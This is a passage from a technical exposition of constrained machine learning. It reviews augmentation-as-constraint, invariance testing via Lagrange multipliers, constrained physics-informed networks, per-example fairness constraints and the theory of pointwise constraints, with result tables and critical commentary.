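$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

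The derivation of the optimal distribution $\lambda$ and the duality bound for convex losses also apply to other transformations, because both treat the loss as a function of $\delta$ and do not depend on how $\delta$ acts on the image.

The sampler may have to change, because Langevin steps need the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, and some transformations don't have one. Posterising, for example, cuts the number of colour levels, and its setting is a whole number. But the search space is much smaller, since an angle is one number while an additive perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is 3,072. The density proportional to the loss is also a better substitute for the worst case in few dimensions, as the tent example showed.

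### Data augmentation as a constraint

Hounie and colleagues use this version for data augmentation. Training on randomly transformed images usually helps, but the wrong transformations do harm: a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Instead of choosing a distribution in advance, they specify a set of transformations and solve

$$\min_\theta\ \operatorname{Clean}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big]\le c.$$

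This is the reverse problem from 2020, with transformations in place of attacks. The multiplier $\nu$ now weights the transformed images, so it controls the amount of augmentation during training. It can fall to zero if the network handles the transformations anyway. Hounie and colleagues also multiply the approximation error in the duality bound by $1+\nu$, a factor missing from Robey and colleagues' version.

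They draw transformations using independent Metropolis–Hastings with uniformly random proposals. Each proposal takes one evaluation of the network and no gradients, so the sampler also works for the four of their sixteen transformations that aren't differentiable. They make only two proposals per image.

Suppose half of the transformations give a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 3. The expected loss is 2 for a uniformly random transformation, 2.44 after two proposals and 2.5 for the density proportional to the loss. Two proposals come close to 2.5, but 2.5 is well below the worst case of 3, so a network that meets the limit on sampled transformations may exceed it on the worst ones. This risk matters less here than in adversarial training, because the aim is ordinary test accuracy.

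The table gives that accuracy in per cent for a wide range of transformation strengths. TrivialAugment applies one random transformation to each image, and Deep AutoAugment searches for a good distribution before training. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. The networks are Wide-ResNets of two sizes.

| Dataset and network | TrivialAugment | Deep AutoAugment | Invariance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
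| CIFAR-10, 40-2 | 96.24 | 96.27 | 97.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 28-10 | 97.51 | 97.27 | 97.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 40-2 | 79.96 | 79.36 | 81.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 28-10 | 84.11 | 83.09 | 84.89 |
| SVHN, 28-10 | 98.07 | 97.93 | 98.01 |

The gains on CIFAR are small but mostly larger than the 95% confidence intervals, which are at most 0.45 points either way. The gains are larger with little data. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a network trained on 2.5% of the images reached 37.85% accuracy, compared with 34.67% for TrivialAugment. The constraint also slows training. On the smaller network, an epoch took 32.5 seconds instead of 12.6. Unlike TrivialAugment, the method also needs tuning. Hounie and colleagues chose the limit $c$ by cross-validation for one network, then adjusted it for the others until the final multiplier was around 0.1.

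It's less clear that the sampler contributed much. Sampling by the loss gave lower test errors than sampling uniformly when both had the same limit, but that limit is stricter when the sampled transformations are harder. The gap was also largest where the uniform version's multiplier had fallen to zero, which means that version had stopped augmenting. A fairer comparison would give each version its own best limit. Taking more than two sampling steps made no significant difference to the test loss.

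The evidence for keeping the clean loss in the objective is better. When Hounie and colleagues allowed only the strongest transformations, training on transformed images alone reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy from 78.4% to 75.2%. Weighting clean and transformed images equally raised it to 80.0%. That experiment used a fixed weight, so it doesn't test the adaptive multiplier.

### Multipliers as a test for invariance

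Another experiment does test what the multipliers reveal. Hounie and colleagues made versions of MNIST by randomly rotating, shifting or rescaling every digit. They then trained on each version with three constraints at once, one for each kind of transformation, all with the same limit. For a simple fully connected network, the final multipliers were:

| Change made to the digits | Rotation multiplier | Shift multiplier | Scaling multiplier |
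|---|---|---|---|
| Full rotation | 0.000 | 1.344 | 1.800 |
| Partial rotation | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| Shift | 3.224 | 0.289 | 4.206 |
| Rescaling | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

In every row, the transformation that produced the data has the smallest multiplier. The same was true for a convolutional network and for Fashion-MNIST, except with rescaled clothing images, where the shift multiplier was smallest. Comparing the sizes of multipliers across rows is not very informative, since all three are close to zero for the rescaled digits.

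A small multiplier means that the constraint barely worsens the training objective for this network and this limit. This is expected when the data already contain rotated digits, since a limit on rotated digits is then easy to meet, but it is useful to learn when nobody knows how the data were produced. A large multiplier is more ambiguous, because the transformation may change the correct label, the training data may contain too few examples of it, or the limit may be too strict.

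Hounie and colleagues also used the multipliers to correct the limits, halving those with zero multipliers and doubling the others. This raised accuracy in all nine cases they report, by 0.3 to 7.8 points. The constraints in these experiments used uniform sampling, so the results support the multiplier but don't test sampling by the loss.

### Points where an equation must hold

A differential equation has to hold at every point of a region, which again gives infinitely many constraints. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) represents the solution by a network $u_\theta(x,t)$. At each point, the residual $r_\theta(x,t)$ is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation. Ordinary PINN training minimises a weighted sum of the average squared residual and the error in the boundary conditions, so the result depends on the weights and on the points chosen. Moro and Chamon instead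 minimise the boundary error subject to

$$\sup_\psi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim\psi}\big[r_\theta(x,t)^2\big]\le c,$$

where $\psi$ ranges over the square-integrable densities on the region. This density plays the role of $\lambda$, and the squared residual plays the role of the loss.

If the average squared residual is zero under the uniform distribution, the residual is zero almost everywhere, so its average is zero under every other density too. The uniform distribution is therefore enough to guarantee an exact solution, although Moro and Chamon argue that no fixed distribution of points can be enough. The worst-case form makes a difference when the network can only make the residual small. For example, a residual of 1 on 1% of the region and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.01 but a maximum of 1.

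They sample points from the density proportional to the squared residual, again with Metropolis–Hastings. They leave methods that use Langevin steps to later work, since these would need the gradient of a residual that already contains derivatives of the network. In each epoch, they discard 4,000 steps and then draw 1,000 points. The table gives relative errors in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten runs. R3 is an existing rule that concentrates points where the residual is high.

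| Equation | PINN | R3 | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, speed 30 | 1.17 ± 0.65 | 0.999 ± 0.53 | 0.971 ± 0.30 |
| Convection, speed 50 | 56.5 ± 20 | 29.0 ± 33 | 3.74 ± 0.87 |
| Reaction–diffusion (3, 3) | 0.745 ± 0.014 | 0.736 ± 0.068 | 1.82 ± 0.74 |
| Reaction–diffusion (3, 5) | 79.6 ± 0.27 | 0.665 ± 0.046 | 0.762 ± 0.11 |
| Eikonal | 87.1 ± 39 | 85.5 ± 27 | 9.95 ± 1.9 |

The constrained method does not fail badly on any of the five problems, while the PINN fails on three and R3 on two. On the easier reaction–diffusion problem, however, the constrained method's error is more than twice that of the others, and it takes about five times as much computation.

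These results test the sampler and the adaptive multiplier together, and the table has no run that combines the multiplier with uniformly redrawn points. Another result suggests that redrawing the points matters a great deal. Constrained training with a fixed set of points failed on convection at speed 30, where even the ordinary PINN succeeded with points redrawn at random. Constrained training with fixed points became accurate after the addition of an invariance constraint, which requires the solution to repeat with a known period.

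The extra computation is easier to justify for a whole family of equations. For convection speeds from 1 to 30, Moro and Chamon sample the speed along with the position and time. Ordinary training matched the error of this approach only with a grid of 30 speeds, which took six times as many residual evaluations per epoch. During training, the sampled points concentrated first at early times and later at high speeds, a pattern the method did not prescribe.

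Moro and Chamon also trained networks on known solutions and required the error on each solution to stay below a limit, so each solution had its own multiplier. Compared with minimising the average error, this reduced the test error on five problems by 6% to 23% in relative terms. These runs used a uniform grid of points, so the gain comes from the separate multipliers.

### A separate limit for every person

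A limit on an average doesn't control how the loss is distributed. If the loss is 0.1 for 99% of people and 10 for the rest, the average is only about 0.2. A pointwise constraint requires $\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\le c$ for almost every data point. Its multiplier is a function $\nu(x,y)\ge0$, and the Lagrangian adds

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\nu(x,y)\big(\ell(f_\theta(x),y)-c\big)\Big]$$

to the objective. Unlike in the robust-training program, these multipliers don't have to integrate to a fixed total, because the limit $c$ is fixed. On a sample of $N$ examples, training keeps $N$ multipliers and raises or lowers each according to its own example.

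Chamon and Ribeiro had already tried this in 2020 on Adult, a census dataset. They trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For every person, they required the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with the recorded gender and with the opposite gender to be at most 0.001. Switching the gender changed about 8% of test-set predictions when the network was trained without this constraint, while the constrained network was insensitive to gender on 99.9% of the test set.

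An average limit did nearly as well, with 0.2% of predictions changing, so there was little need for pointwise constraints on this task. Removing gender from the inputs would also have made the predictions exactly insensitive to it. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that this is easy to do here, though it can cause other fairness problems. They are more interested in the multipliers, about 96% of which were zero at the end of training.

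Chamon and Ribeiro found that the people with the largest multipliers were more likely to be married, non-white, born outside the US or holders of a master's degree. They describe this group as the top 20% of individuals, but only 4% had a positive multiplier, so they probably mean the top 20% of those, which is less than 1% of the training set. They infer that the classifier also had to overcome other prejudices correlated with sexism. The multipliers alone don't establish this, because the constraint raises the loss wherever gender helps to predict income, whatever the reason.

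### Everywhere Learning

In *Everywhere Learning*, published in June 2026, Boero and colleagues ask when pointwise constraints can be learned from a sample. A sample can't enforce a constraint at points it doesn't contain, so the answer depends on how much those points matter. At the optimum, they show, the multiplier function is a ratio:

$$\nu^\star(x,y)=\frac{\text{sensitivity of the optimum to the constraint at }(x,y)}{\text{probability density of the data at }(x,y)}.$$

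It is large where a constraint matters a lot but examples are rare. If it never exceeds $\nu_{\max}$, and $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta$ are the sampling errors of the objective and the constraint loss, then with high probability

$$|D^\star-\hat D^\star|\le 2\zeta_0+\nu_{\max}\,\zeta.$$

With both errors at 0.02 and $\nu_{\max}=5$, the bound is 0.14. In the earlier problem of minimising $(\theta-1)^2$ subject to $\theta\le x$, all the sensitivity is concentrated at $x=0$, so the ratio has no upper limit and the bound gives no guarantee.

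Boero and colleagues propose clipping the multipliers at a chosen $\nu_{\max}$. They prove that this gives the dual of a relaxed problem, in which any point may exceed its limit with a penalty of $\nu_{\max}$ per unit of excess. If $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 in the same example, clipping at 18 changes the answer from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=0.1$, and the constraint then fails for 10% of inputs. Clipping therefore makes the problem learnable by giving up part of the requirement. Boero and colleagues expect the relaxation to affect only a small set of points, but the size of that set depends on the problem.

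For networks, the theorem also needs a convex constraint loss, a strongly convex objective and a class that comes within $\alpha$ of every average of its members. The approximation must now hold at almost every point, because closeness on average wouldn't protect a constraint at each one. If we solve the problem with one constraint per training example exactly, the objective is within

$$(1+V)M\alpha+3\zeta_0+\nu_{\max}\,\zeta$$

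of $P^\star$, where $V$ is the average multiplier of a slightly tightened problem. The model also meets the constraint on all but a small share of new data, which shrinks as the sample grows. The fixed term $(1+V)M\alpha$ has the same form as for average constraints and makes the guarantee near-PACC.

Nobody can solve that constrained problem exactly for a neural network, and the result for the dual procedure is weaker. It promises only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian is good, and it replaces the fixed term by the larger of that term and

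$$-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\hat\nu_n\big(\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)-c\big).$$

This quantity is large when examples with large multipliers lie well below their limits. Boero and colleagues don't bound it, but anyone can compute it for a trained model. Even the existence claim is doubtful, because the earlier two-constraint example, in which no minimiser at a dual optimum met both limits, also works with one constraint at each of two data points.

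### The coding experiment

In the experiment, the network receives a programming task and a workflow, which is a plan in which several language-model agents pass work to each other, and predicts whether the workflow will solve the task. The tasks come from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval. Boero and colleagues minimised the average cross-entropy while limiting the cross-entropy on each example, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

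HumanEval supplied far fewer training examples than MBPP, and its examples received larger multipliers, as the ratio above suggests. With multipliers clipped at 1, accuracy on HumanEval rose by 10.0% relative to ordinary training, while accuracy on MBPP fell by 0.7%. The loss fell by 11.2% on HumanEval and rose by 41.1% on MBPP, where most of the increase came from examples that the network still classified correctly. Without clipping, almost every test example had a loss below 1.5, which is a lenient bound because a loss of 1.5 means a probability of 22% for the correct answer.

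This is evidence that separate multipliers can shift training towards neglected examples. The experiment doesn't test the bounds, and its only baseline is ordinary training. Giving all HumanEval examples a larger fixed weight might have had much the same effect.

### Multipliers for unseen examples

Giving each training example its own multiplier leaves new examples without one. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) therefore train a second model to compute the multiplier from the example. This restriction on the multipliers adds at most $B$ times the average distance between the optimal multiplier function and the closest one the second model can represent. The learned multiplier estimates how sensitive the best objective value is to the constraint at an unseen point. In image classification, agent workflows, language-model unlearning and power-grid control, sufficiently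 flexible multiplier models performed nearly as well as separate multipliers.

Their recovery theorem covers every minimiser at the learned multiplier, which the June result did not. It relies on strong convexity, and its bound contains square roots of the errors. With Lipschitz and curvature constants of 1, multipliers of at most 1, an approximation error of 0.01 and no other errors, the bound allows the limit to be exceeded by 0.4 on average. The experiments use an augmented Lagrangian, which avoids the need for strong convexity.
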